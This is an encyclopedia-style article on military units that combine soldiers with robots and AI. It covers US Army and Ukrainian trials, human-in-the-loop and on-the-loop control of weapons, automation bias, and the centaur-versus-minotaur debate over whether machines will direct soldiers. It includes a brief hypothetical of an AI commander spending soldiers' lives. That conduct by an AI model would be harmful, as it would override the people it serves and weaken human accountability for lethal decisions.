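# Military units of soldiers and robots: command, trust and rivalry

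## Terms and background

A mixed unit is a military unit in which soldiers carry out a mission together with robots or artificial intelligence (AI) software. The US Army has been trying out such units since 2023, and Ukraine sends ground robots into combat alongside its infantry. A ground robot here means any uncrewed ground vehicle, whether a person drives it remotely or it moves by itself. Much of the work on mixed units is engineering, but the harder questions are who commands whom, when soldiers should rely on a machine, and what happens when a soldier and a machine are candidates for the same job.

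### One platoon

*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes each post in the US Army's first platoon of soldiers and robots. An experimental infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia, began setting up the platoon in September 2023. It had 18 infantry soldiers. Four made up the headquarters: the platoon leader, the platoon sergeant, a radio operator and a driver. Five made up an air section, which flew a reconnaissance drone, a drone that drops munitions, and loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle, then dive at a target and explode). The other nine ran the ground robots, which were three small vehicles called ORIGINs, each normally carrying a machine gun, and two unarmed four-legged robots, or robot dogs.

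Each ORIGIN needed two soldiers, one to drive it and a team leader to fire its gun. Each robot dog had its own operator. The drones needed a pilot or someone to mark a route for them.

People gave all the orders in the platoon, through the usual chain of command. The commander of the battalion or company the platoon supported gave guidance to the platoon leader, who decided where every robot went. A staff sergeant ran each section. In the field, the drones went first, the ground robots followed, and the soldiers stayed behind both, so that the enemy's first shots would hit a machine.

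### Remote control and autonomy

Remote control, also called teleoperation, means a person steers the machine continuously from a distance. Autonomy means the machine chooses its own actions after someone has given it a task. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that autonomy is a matter of degree. The robot dog at Fort Moore was at the bottom of the scale, since it did nothing without its operator. The reconnaissance drone was a little higher, because it could fly itself between points that the operator had marked. An autonomous weapon, which the US Department of Defense defines as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", would be near the top. Most military robots are still near the bottom, and Hepworth and colleagues describe remote control as their predominant use.

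The controls alone are a poor guide to how autonomous a machine is, because a tap on a screen can start either a fixed routine or a plan that the machine generates itself. In a second Fort Moore trial, in September 2024, an infantry platoon leader controlled two ground vehicles, two robot dogs and several drones from a single tablet and started each machine with a tap, Christopher Estrada reported for DVIDS, the US military's media service.

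Autonomy in weapons is usually described by the human's place in "the loop", the cycle from spotting a target to firing at it. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop watches and can step in, but the machine goes ahead if that person does nothing. Oliverio (2026) reported in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that the army tested a counter-drone turret at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026. The turret's weapon needed a soldier's authorization, so that soldier was in the loop. If the turret had fired at every incoming drone unless someone pressed a stop button, the same soldier would have been on the loop. The difference matters a great deal when time is short, because an operator's hesitation prevents the shot in the first arrangement and allows it in the second. One unit can also mix levels of autonomy, as in the Fort Bragg trial,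 which used autonomous trucks and drone swarms on the same problem as the turret.

### Command and control

Command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force does, and to answer for it. Control is narrower and means directing and checking how others carry out particular activities. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues draw on, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also decides and leads. American doctrine combines command and control in a single term. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the US Army's announcement of its 2019 manual *Mission Command*, uses "command and control" for the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission.

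The narrower Australian usage is more helpful for mixed units. Under it, a soldier operating a robot dog controls the dog but commands nobody, while the platoon leader commands the whole platoon and may never touch a controller. Machines can already handle some control tasks, such as keeping a drone on its route. It is much less clear that a machine could hold any part of command, because somebody has to be accountable for the result.

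In mission command, the superior states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. It originated in the Prussian army about 150 years ago. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and NATO all say they use it today, but their practice varies considerably. Mission command cannot work without the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, general method and desired end state.

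Under mission command, a company commander might order a squad to keep the defenders of a house under fire until a second squad has crossed the street. The squad leader chooses the positions, the windows and the rate of fire. If the second squad gets stuck halfway, the first keeps firing without asking, because the purpose of the order is clear. A soldier steering a gun robot can follow the same order, but the robot itself cannot while the soldier makes all its choices. Whether mission command can extend to machines becomes a practical question only as they become more autonomous.

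### Trust and its failures

Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. For example, a drone's recognition software might find nine out of ten vehicles in open fields but only five out of ten under trees. An operator with well-calibrated trust would accept the software's report that a field is empty, but would send someone to check a wood.

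Hepworth and colleagues define trust as confidence in a system's reliability. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A tired soldier who doubts a device may follow it anyway, so researchers who ask people how much they trust a machine are measuring something different from those who observe what people do with it. According to Hepworth and colleagues, over-trust leads operators to miss errors and malfunctions. Under-trust leaves useful capabilities idle and often adds to the operator's workload.

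Psychologists have named two of the resulting mistakes. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on its failure to report something, when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an operator might report a wood clear because the screen marks no vehicle, even though fresh tracks lead into the trees. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is likely to be better than one's own judgment, perhaps because the software recently made one memorable mistake. Applying either label requires knowing how reliable the machine is, since it is sensible to ignore software that is usually wrong.

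### Subordination, cooperation and competition

Subordination means that one party directs the other. At Fort Moore, the leader of the ground section directed the gun robots and set their rate of fire, much as a weapons squad leader does with machine guns. In principle, a machine can also direct humans. Writers on the subject call a team a centaur if a human directs the machines and a minotaur if a machine directs the humans.

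Cooperation means that each party depends on the other for a shared task. When riflemen had to clear a building, the robot-dog operators went in with the lead squad and told it what was behind a wall or up a set of stairs. The squad needed the dog's camera, and the dog was useless without soldiers to steer it and act on what the camera showed. The term human-machine teaming emphasizes this mutual dependence. Militaries and researchers use it for people and partly autonomous machines working on a shared task. Under a US Air Force Research Laboratory definition, reproduced in SLDinfo's *Human Machine Teaming* (2024), designers should consider how people and machines depend on one another within a task. A remotely driven robot dog is at best a borderline member of a team in that sense.

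Competition means rivalry for tasks, posts, resources or standing. The Fort Moore plan gave the robots the task of drawing the enemy's first fire, but riflemen in the lead platoon often opened fire too early and drew it themselves. Young and Winstead also warn that radios, drones and robots can jam one another unless commanders ration the frequencies. Robots have no ambitions, so the rivalry is over how an army assigns tasks, posts and radio channels, and soldiers, their branches and their commanders gain or lose by those decisions.

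Command, trust and rivalry can all occur in one assault. The section leader orders a gun robot to fire on a trench, the lead squad waits for that fire before it moves, and a rifleman who sees a target shoots before the robot does. An improvement in one of these relations may not improve the others. For example, a more autonomous robot might be a better partner for the squad but leave its operator without a post.

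### From bomb disposal to robotic combat

Bomb-disposal robots have existed for decades, as Jen Judson noted in Army Times in 2023. They follow the simplest pattern, in which a specialist steers a machine from a safe distance.

In the 2010s military planners began to describe machines as members of a team. The Australian Army launched a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy in 2018, and a later paper in the army's series, *From Tools to Teammates*, treats the integration of soldiers with autonomous systems as the key to benefiting from the technology. American plans for armored units assumed less autonomy at first. A January 2019 campaign plan called for robotic combat vehicles in three sizes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*, these would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, while their operators rode in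 the crewed vehicles. Planners hoped that one operator might eventually control several robotic vehicles.

Ryan (2018), *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces*, is a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington by Mick Ryan, then a major general in the Australian Army. It called it a near certainty that by the middle of the 21st century ground forces would employ tens of thousands of robots and AI would shape human commanders' decisions. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, Ryan (2026) wrote that things had changed even faster than he anticipated. He was assessing his own forecast, but he is probably right about the robots. His evidence comes mainly from the war in Ukraine, and the ground robots he describes there are little evidence of AI's influence on commanders' decisions.

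The American plan for integrated platoons took shape in 2023. General James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, wanted robots to make first contact with the enemy and soldiers to keep making the ethical decisions in combat. His deputy, Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, told Judson that a robot might put the soldier in a position of advantage, or might be more like a working dog, which the soldier has to bring to the place where it can do what only it can do. Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, whose office was to supply the equipment, said that autonomous off-road driving was still hard. He thought fully developed formations were possible by 2030 but more likely between 2035 and 2040. The first, less complete formations were to reach units in 2027, in armor and infantry versions, according to Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*.

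Software delayed the work. Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the army was pulling back from the ground-autonomy software it had spent years developing and was negotiating to buy a commercial product. Rasch wanted to go from needing four operators for one robot to having one operator control four. Two platoons' worth of upgraded robots were due back with soldiers between October and December 2026.

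On October 1, 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and to build autonomous capability into at least six kinds of formation (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). Telle also extended two specialist trades, for drone operators and robotics technicians, to all units that could use them. The first technicians graduated that month (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*). If a unit's total strength stays fixed, each new drone or robotics post must replace a post in another trade. In his foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve nonetheless kept the soldier at the center and described technology as only extending the army's reach.

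In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones. Ryan notes that the ground robots still needed human operators. In September 2026, Ukraine disclosed Operation Vivaldi, a campaign around Lyman. Ryan takes this as a sign that ground robots are becoming essential to successful attacks.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot run the experiments that would settle most questions about mixed units. To find out whether soldiers under fire rely too much on an autonomous machine, for example, they would have to vary the machine's reliability at random in real combat. They have to use other methods, all of which are approximations. They can use conceptual arguments to work out what follows from a definition, and hypothetical cases to learn what people think is right, but neither method records how anyone behaved. Laboratory experiments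 record how people behave and can isolate a cause, but the participants are rarely in danger. Surveys of officers record what they expect to do or would prefer.

Field trials put real soldiers beside real machines, but the opponent is not trying to kill them. The army that wants the program also often writes the account. Young and Winstead, for example, published theirs in the US Army's *Infantry* magazine. Observation of units at war and records of combat cover situations where the danger is real, but the cases are few, several things change at once, and secrecy or publicity affects what gets reported. In interviews, people can explain why they acted as they did, but hindsight often distorts their answers.

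The level of autonomy affects all of these. A soldier who follows a remotely driven robot into a building is mostly trusting the colleague at the controls, and the likely failures are a lost radio link, a flat battery or a jammed gun. A machine that picks its own route or target can also misinterpret its surroundings, perhaps without any sign of the error, and every copy of the same software may make the same mistake. Automation bias hardly arises with a machine that makes no judgments of its own. Greater autonomy could even reverse the effect on jobs. At Fort Moore, each additional gun robot required two more soldiers, but if one operator could run four robots, fewer operators would be needed.

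Some findings about remotely driven robots should apply more readily to self-driving ones. A flat battery stops either kind, and riflemen can shoot too soon in front of either. Findings about radio interference apply only partly, since an autonomous robot can carry on for a while without its link, but the person on the loop needs that link to step in.

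## The argument over whether machines will direct soldiers

The terms centaur and minotaur come from a disagreement about who will lead mixed units. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, argued that humans should lead because human-led teams would fight better. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke replied in 2023 that machines would lead in much of land and sea warfare because teams led by machines would win. Both arguments are conceptual and draw on chess, warehouses and air defense. Many of the machines they discuss did not exist at the time of writing.

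### The case for the centaur

Scharre (2015) argued in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* that people and machines together would outperform either alone, with people commanding the mission and no longer doing every task by hand. Machines are faster and more precise than people, and better at repetitive tasks in orderly surroundings. But they are "brittle", meaning that they often fail badly outside the conditions they were programmed for, whereas people can adapt to situations that nobody planned for. Scharre's model was "centaur" chess, which Garry Kasparov founded after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. The player tries out moves on a chess program and then decides which to make. At the time, such pairs played better than people or programs alone.

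*Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015) reports that in November 2015 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work presented human-machine teaming as a core part of Pentagon strategy.

Scharre gave the fullest version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report distinguishes three roles a person can have in an attack. An essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. A moral agent judges whether the attack is worth the harm it may do. A fail-safe stops the weapon if it malfunctions or the situation changes.

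An American F-15E crew performed all three roles over Serbia on April 17, 1999. The crew launched a missile at the suspected position of a mobile radar, and the weapons officer steered it remotely using an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

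Scharre expected machines to take over the operator's role in many weapons, often with better results. He thought the other two roles would be far harder to automate. His example of a good division of labor is C-RAM, an American gun system that protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. It automatically finds and tracks incoming rounds, aims the gun and avoids firing near friendly aircraft, but an operator must verify each target and press a button before the gun fires. Scharre compared this operator to a circuit breaker in a stock market, because the operator keeps one error from setting off a series of wrong shots.

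In a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, he illustrated the moral role with an encounter he had with a little girl when he was a soldier. He said a robot programmed to comply with the laws of war would have fired at her. The example shows that following the law is not always enough, but it doesn't rule out a machine that could learn to hold its fire. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* suggests that recent AI may make it possible to train weapons to act morally, although they would still need human oversight.

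Scharre also saw weaknesses in his own case. He warned that operators who trust a system too much are in the loop "in name only". He noted that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can switch to a mode in which the person is only on the loop, because missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. In a footnote, he conceded that in fast chess, with 30 to 60 seconds per move, the human partner added nothing and might do harm. He expected this to become true of slower games as computers improved, and eventually of games at any speed.

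### The case for the minotaur

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) accepts that people and machines will fight in teams, but disputes the view that people will make the decisions.

Sparrow and Henschke begin with the uneven progress of AI and robotics. The researchers who planned AI's founding workshop at Dartmouth College hoped to make significant advances on language and abstract reasoning in a single summer. Things that children and animals do easily, such as recognizing objects, walking and handling things, turned out to be especially hard for machines. By 2023 AI research was advancing much faster than robotics, so Sparrow and Henschke expected machines to replace people who direct work sooner than people who do physical work.

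Their main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses. Software decides what to ship and where to store goods, choosing locations that minimize collection time, so products have no fixed place. A handheld device tells workers what to collect and where to find it, and they could not find the product without it. The software has considerable autonomy in assigning tasks, while people do the lifting and packing. Long-haul trucking is moving the same way. Software assigns loads and routes, sensors monitor the driver, and some systems automatically penalize infractions.

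The warehouse shows that people can work under a machine's direction when conditions are easy. The company controls the building and knows what is in it, and nobody is trying to deceive the software. Military supply depots are similar, and Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs there "at the very least". Their argument that minotaurs will also be used in combat needs more support.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that war on land and at sea still needs people to do manual work. The success of drones has hidden this, because an aircraft doesn't have to cross mud or open a door. Soldiers still have to clear buildings, dig defenses, and haul and load ammunition, and sailors have to service engines. Meanwhile, software can find targets in near real time by combining drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals. Scharre doubts that machines can judge which targets are appropriate, but they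 reply that the setting often makes this easy, since in some areas every enemy tank or submarine may be a legitimate target.

They also argue that as combat gets faster, an army that waits for a person to allocate targets will lose to one that lets machines do it, so armies will have a strong incentive to adopt minotaurs. Critics later raised the concern about speed at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

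The arguments about hands and speed are strongest in different kinds of combat. Missile defense is extremely fast but needs few hands during the engagement. Infantry combat needs many, but it is often slow enough for a person to decide. CNAS points out that running attackers cover little ground in the time it takes to authorize a shot. Artillery is a better case for the minotaur, because crews must move and load the guns while software can pick targets quickly.

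The last step in Sparrow and Henschke's argument is that a machine's advice will eventually have the force of an order, at first psychologically and perhaps later under formal rules. In 2022 the US Army, which was developing a headset to show soldiers tactical data, asked industry for software to detect targets, help plan missions and act as a "digital battlefield assistant". Sparrow and Henschke expect automation bias to make soldiers reluctant to contradict such an assistant. They also argue that once it is reliable and detects more than soldiers can, ignoring it will endanger their comrades.

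They suspect that this has already happened with C-RAM and with Phalanx, a similar automated close-in weapon. They call a team a minotaur if the person in the loop is unlikely to contradict the machine. By that definition, C-RAM, Scharre's model of a centaur, may be one of the first minotaurs. However, they don't report how often operators refuse to fire.

They think an AI could eventually do a general's job. AI already excels at games, including wargames, because it can learn by playing them many times. The main obstacle they see is that military simulations don't yet represent real weapons, units and terrain accurately enough.

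### Ethical objections

Sparrow and Henschke find minotaurs troubling but think the moral case for them is strong. Better target identification could prevent friendly fire, and faster decisions could put soldiers in less danger. A side fighting a just war also has a moral reason to win it. They consider several objections to this case.

One fear about AI command is that an AI general might use soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful robot. Evidence that minotaurs, teams in which an AI directs humans, win battles with fewer deaths would answer the concern that the AI would waste lives. It would not answer the objection that a machine should not make decisions about human lives at all, however well it performs.

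Immanuel Kant's view that we must treat people as ends, and never solely as means, supports the second fear. A machine seems unable to show that kind of respect, so soldiers under its direction may be reduced to tools. The republican tradition in political philosophy raises a related objection, because it holds that people are unfree when they are subject to someone's arbitrary power. Power is less arbitrary when those who hold it have to give reasons and consider the interests of the people under them. Machines cannot take part in giving reasons, so any power they have over people seems arbitrary.

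Sparrow and Henschke reply that human command has the same problems. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and their superiors may send them to their deaths without justifying it to them.

This reply seems stronger against the Kantian objection than against the republican one. A soldier can't demand reasons from a human commander during an assault, but a court or an inquiry can do so later and punish the commander. Those checks make human command less arbitrary, but they would work for an AI's orders only if some person had reviewed them and could defend them. The appeal to consent is also incomplete, because people who enlisted to serve under human officers did not clearly agree to serve under software.

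Sparrow and Henschke admit that the objections retain some force, because giving machines authority to send people to their deaths seems to imply that machines are more important than people, or at least better. But if it is wrong for a machine to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how it could be acceptable for a machine to kill them. An army that uses autonomous weapons would therefore struggle to object on principle to machines commanding soldiers.

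They also ask whom parents should blame when a machine sends their child to die, and they expect the law to assign responsibility to someone further up the chain of command. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. It also points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, so opacity alone is not a reason to object to AI in particular.

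But naming a responsible person solves only part of the problem. If an officer had neither the time nor the information to change a machine's decision, punishing that officer would be unfair and would do little to improve the next decision. This may be the most useful of the objections, because it implies a practical requirement that whoever has to answer for an AI's orders must have a real chance to stop them.

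About a year after the article, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke added a political worry in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Henschke thought civilians might distrust an invading force directed by AI even if it obeyed every law. Sparrow imagined a soldier at a checkpoint whose only explanation for being there was "A computer told me to be here". He also said AI might win people over if it reduced civilian casualties.

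Keeping a human in charge still leaves some moral problems. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on human-machine teams, argues that people in these teams can become morally "enmeshed" with the machines, and that this may contribute to moral injury. Moral injury is the lasting distress people can suffer when they feel they have taken part in a wrong.

### Scharre's answer

Scharre and Sparrow (2023) debated the article in *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*, a US Army War College podcast. Scharre called it a great paper and conceded the point about chess. He said that programs were now so good that "the human just gets in the way", and that Kasparov had therefore moved on to a "shepherd" model, in which the person chooses the right AI system for a job rather than helping with each move.

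Scharre's main answer was that people should keep some tasks even if machines can do them better. He was willing to hand over tasks where only accuracy and reliability matter, as might be the case with driving. But he called decisions about the use of force the essence of the military profession, and said that society may want professionals to be responsible for them. He had made a similar argument in an interview, Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), where he proposed imagining that robots could do anything and then asking which lethal decisions people should still make, and why.

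He also stressed that armies choose whether to adopt a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. Armed forces can be slow to accept machines that threaten their identity, as navies were when steam replaced sail. He estimated that AI received about 1 percent of the US defense budget, although officials called it a priority.

In 2015 he had expected the centaur to win. In the debate, he instead defended human judgment even where it might lose, and he acknowledged that a country that falls behind militarily could cease to exist. Sparrow pressed him on this, saying that if an enemy committed fully to AI command and it worked, it would be hard to hold back just because following machines felt dehumanizing. The one firm limit Sparrow set was that nobody should start a war because a machine chose to.

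Sparrow and Scharre still disagree mostly about how strong the competitive pressure will be, and neither had much direct evidence. An anecdote from Sparrow supports Scharre's side. About ten years earlier, Sparrow had asked people who predicted that AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and hardly any of them said they would.

### Does advice that is seldom refused amount to command?

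Researchers at George Mason University in Virginia had already designed a framework in which a machine can openly direct people. Hieb, Costa and Fernandes, in *Command and Control of Mixed Human and Robotic Forces*, describe humans and robots alike as agents pursuing goals. An agent can have three abilities. It can match sensor data to a goal, as a sensor does, prepare possible responses, as a staff does, or select a response, as a commander does. They calculate its level of autonomy as

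level = RD + 2 × RP + 4 × RS

where RD (response demand), RP (response production) and RS (response selection) are each 1 if the agent performs that function and 0 if it does not. A camera that only raises an alarm is at level 1. Software that spots a threat and drafts responses, but leaves the choice to someone else, is at level 3. An agent that does everything is at level 7. The formula gives every combination its own number, but it is not a simple scale of ability. An agent that only chooses between other people's options is at level 4, above the software that does all the preparation.

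In their example scenario, engineers, drones and ground robots respond to an earthquake in a small town. The drones identify where the engineers must go, and both the drones and the engineers control the ground robots. Since one agent can pursue several goals at once, a drone could direct an engineer on one task and take directions on another. The framework shows that such a force can be described consistently, but not that it would work. The researchers planned to evaluate it in simulations. The same three people have a related paper in the International C2 Institute's *21st ICCRTS Proceedings*, from a 2016 conference.

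Hieb and colleagues base an agent's level on the decision rights the organization grants it. An assistant that only recommends targets would stay at level 3 even if soldiers accepted every recommendation. Sparrow thinks such formal arrangements can mislead, and in the debate he urged people to look at how systems operate in practice.

He is right that practice matters, but we can't learn much from a low refusal rate alone. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations and 98 are correct. An operator who checks them all and catches both mistakes accepts 98, while an operator who checks nothing accepts 100. Their refusal rates are almost the same, but only the second operator has let the machine decide. To tell them apart, we need to know whether each accepted the two wrong recommendations.

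Advice also starts to work like an order if a soldier has to justify every refusal but never has to justify agreeing. Having a good reason to follow advice doesn't by itself make it an order. A patrol would be foolish to keep walking when its mine detector sounds, but the detector doesn't command the patrol. A machine would be much more like a commander if it also set the patrol's goals, as Sparrow and Henschke expect.

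Even then, the machine would have control and much of the power to decide but not full command, since a person would keep the responsibility. The team would still be a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke often write "control, supervision, or command" as if the differences didn't matter much, but they matter a great deal when deciding who is to blame.

Another reason C-RAM is an awkward example of a minotaur is that the machine needs its operator's permission to fire and doesn't send the operator anywhere. An operator who always gives permission is redundant rather than subordinate to the machine. A gun crew hauling shells to fire at targets that software has chosen is a much clearer example.

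Advice can still gradually turn into something like command without anyone deciding it should. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that automation bias leads people to defer to machines instead of using their own judgment, and that it erodes the practice through which commanders develop intuition. If they are right, an operator who could catch the software's mistakes today might miss them after several years of agreeing with it. In the discussion with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow suggests a remedy from airlines that train people to consider that their instruments may be wrong. He thinks soldiers also need to practice without AI, or they will lose the skills they need to check it.

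### Where the team begins and ends

Sparrow and Henschke accept that the same force can be a minotaur or a centaur depending on where one draws its boundary. If an AI leads a squad and a human officer commands the AI, the squad is a minotaur on its own but forms a centaur with the officer. The same is true of an AI general whose war aims come from elected leaders. In the debate, Sparrow compared this to Uber, where an algorithm tells drivers where to go but people run the company.

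Which boundary to use depends on the question. To find out who is accountable, we look up the chain of command until we reach a person who could have decided otherwise. Whom soldiers obey and whether they can object are questions about the squad, because a human general makes little difference to a rifleman whose instructions all come from software.

The person at the top must also have real influence. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) could push war beyond the speed of human thought, which would make commander's intent decisive. People would then command mostly in advance. That could still be command if their intent constrained the machines and someone could change it in time, but otherwise the larger centaur would be mostly nominal.

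Sparrow and Henschke define a minotaur, a team in which a machine directs people, too broadly when they include the people who load and repair an autonomous weapon. Mechanics also work around the needs of an ordinary truck, and nobody thinks the truck directs them. The crew would be part of a minotaur only if the weapon decided what they did next. The Fort Moore platoon was not a minotaur however broadly the term is defined, because people gave all the orders.

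### Heads and bodies since 2023

The claim that machines are good at thinking tasks is now better supported. In 2015 Scharre called machine intelligence brittle, but allowed that major advances in methods such as neural networks could change that. Those advances have since happened. By the 2023 debate, he was surprised by how well GPT-4 did on the bar exam and other tests. Sparrow said he would once have guessed that AI was 30 years from writing good philosophy essays, but that ChatGPT was already outperforming many of his students.

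Military use of AI has grown quickly since then. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, reached 1.5 million users in about six months, according to Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, writes that AI can increasingly support and even emulate parts of operational planning, but warns against relying on it uncritically. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reported that the chief expects the advantage to go to the side whose system has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions. These examples mostly show AI as an adviser, and heavy use of a chatbot is weak evidence that AI can run a battle. But they suggest that the step from advice to orders deserves attention now. Scharre himself told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would take on more of the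 thinking in war and that the pace might eventually exceed human limits, though this could take several decades.

The claim about bodies has held up less well. Ground robots now fight alongside Ukrainian infantry and do some of the dangerous physical work. But they can do this mainly because human operators steer them, which gets around the machines' poor perception. Robots still struggle to move independently over rough ground, and the US Army's trouble with its off-road driving software fits what Sparrow and Henschke said. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* repeats their premise that AI is better at thinking tasks than physical ones, but it borrows their wording and so adds little independent support.

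Better robots would not necessarily put humans back in charge. Sparrow and Henschke warn that the software that robots need to handle the physical world might also make AI better at strategy. If robots could do the physical work and AI could do the planning, there would be less need for either minotaurs or centaurs.

With remote control, software could also choose the targets and routes while a soldier steers the robot that does the physical work. Neither image describes this arrangement, in which the soldier would control one machine while taking directions from another, much like a truck driver whose route comes from an algorithm.

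## Treating a machine as a subordinate

A soldier needs a controller and a radio link to steer a robot, but an officer can command one only if it can take in a purpose and some limits, choose its own method, notice when the plan no longer fits, and report back. Few machines in service come close to this. Hepworth and colleagues, who have made the most detailed attempt to extend mission command to robots, list greater autonomy among the main requirements for doing so. They point out that a robot with a few fixed actions may be very useful to troops but of little use to a commander, because it cannot interpret the commander's intent or manage risk. At Fort Moore, for example, the operators were the platoon leader's subordinates, and the robots were their equipment.

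Under the US Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. A captain therefore stays responsible for the result of a task whether a lieutenant or a machine carries it out. But the manual also makes subordinates accountable to their commander for how they use their authority. A captain can withdraw a faulty robot or have engineers retrain it, but cannot hold it accountable.

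The manual favors delegating because nobody is well enough informed to make every important decision in a battle, and leaders on the spot often understand the situation better. That reasoning supports delegating to a robot only if the robot understands what is in front of it rather than just recording it.

### The seven principles

The US Army's version of mission command has seven principles, which Joint Base Langley-Eustis lists as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) assessed whether these principles could apply to armed robots. In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues reproduced Bunker's assessments and added their own for six of the seven principles.

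| Bunker's verdict, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues' verdict, 2026 | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Mutual trust |
| Yes and no | Yes | Commander's intent; mission orders |
| Yes and no | Yes, with a qualification | Shared understanding ("functional confidence"); disciplined initiative ("functionally bounded") |
| Yes | Yes | Risk acceptance |
| Yes | Not assessed | Competence |

They base the upgrades on recent advances in AI, their literature review, and a fictional vignette in which a robot evacuates a wounded soldier. The vignette clarifies their meaning, but it isn't evidence that a real robot would do as well.

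Both verdicts on mutual trust are "no", which seems right. In Australian doctrine, mutual trust comes from shared confidence and depends on competence at the task. A captain can become confident in a robot by watching it work, but the robot doesn't develop comparable confidence in the captain. A sergeant trusts a captain not to waste the squad's lives, and to stand by a reasonable decision that turns out badly. That trust makes the sergeant more willing to take chances and to report bad news. A robot has no life or career at stake, so it has nothing to entrust. It would carry out an order the same way whether the captain was careful or careless.

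The captain also has fewer grounds for trusting a machine than for trusting a person. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people asking whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is reliable, capable, ethical or sincere. Wood thinks a machine could pass enough tests to count as reliable, capable and even, loosely speaking, ethical, but doubts that it could be sincere. Bunker was more pessimistic about ethics. According to the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which published the paper, Bunker wrote that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice.

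Hepworth and colleagues think one-way confidence may be enough. For simple tasks it probably is, since a robot doesn't need reassurance before it takes a risk. But in the doctrine they use, initiative and risk acceptance depend on mutual trust between commander and subordinate. If a machine cannot take part in that trust, those two principles can apply to it, as they say they do, only in a weaker sense than they apply to a person.

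Their "yes" on shared understanding is harder to defend, and Bunker's "yes and no" still seems the better answer. They argue that a robot can hold a working model of the mission, its goals and its limits, even if it doesn't understand them as a person does, but they also call shared understanding between people and machines an open research problem. Researchers have measured it only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and have not defined what the machine's half would be. A robot and a captain can easily use the same word for different things. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, gives the example of a ground robot that reports an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. The number measures how well the image fits the software's model of a truck. In fog, or when an enemy has set up cardboard wheels as a decoy, it may be a poor guide to whether a truck is there.

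Hepworth and colleagues argue that commander's intent, as a statement of goals and constraints, is just what a machine needs to guide its choices. That is true of the parts that can be written in a form the machine can process, and they describe two early attempts at such a form, a command language for swarms and a formal vocabulary for teams. Language models have also made it much easier for software to work from a plainly worded purpose than it was in 2020. But intent matters most when the order no longer applies and the subordinate has to work out what the commander would want in a situation that nobody described. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), a US Air Force major's monograph for the army's staff college, argues that people are more likely than machines to grasp guidance that is hard to program. Michael would also rather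 see a person acknowledge an order, in words or body language, than rely on a blinking green light.

Hepworth and colleagues consider mission orders, which leave the method open, well suited to machines. This is plausible for narrow tasks, since a route planner already works this way, but they concede that broader missions involve implied actions that need more context. Devitt expects orders to machines to develop in the opposite direction from mission orders. She thinks machines need orders that spell out many more options and authorize particular decisions in advance, whereas people need room to interpret. If she is right, broader missions will require longer orders, which at some point will no longer be mission orders.

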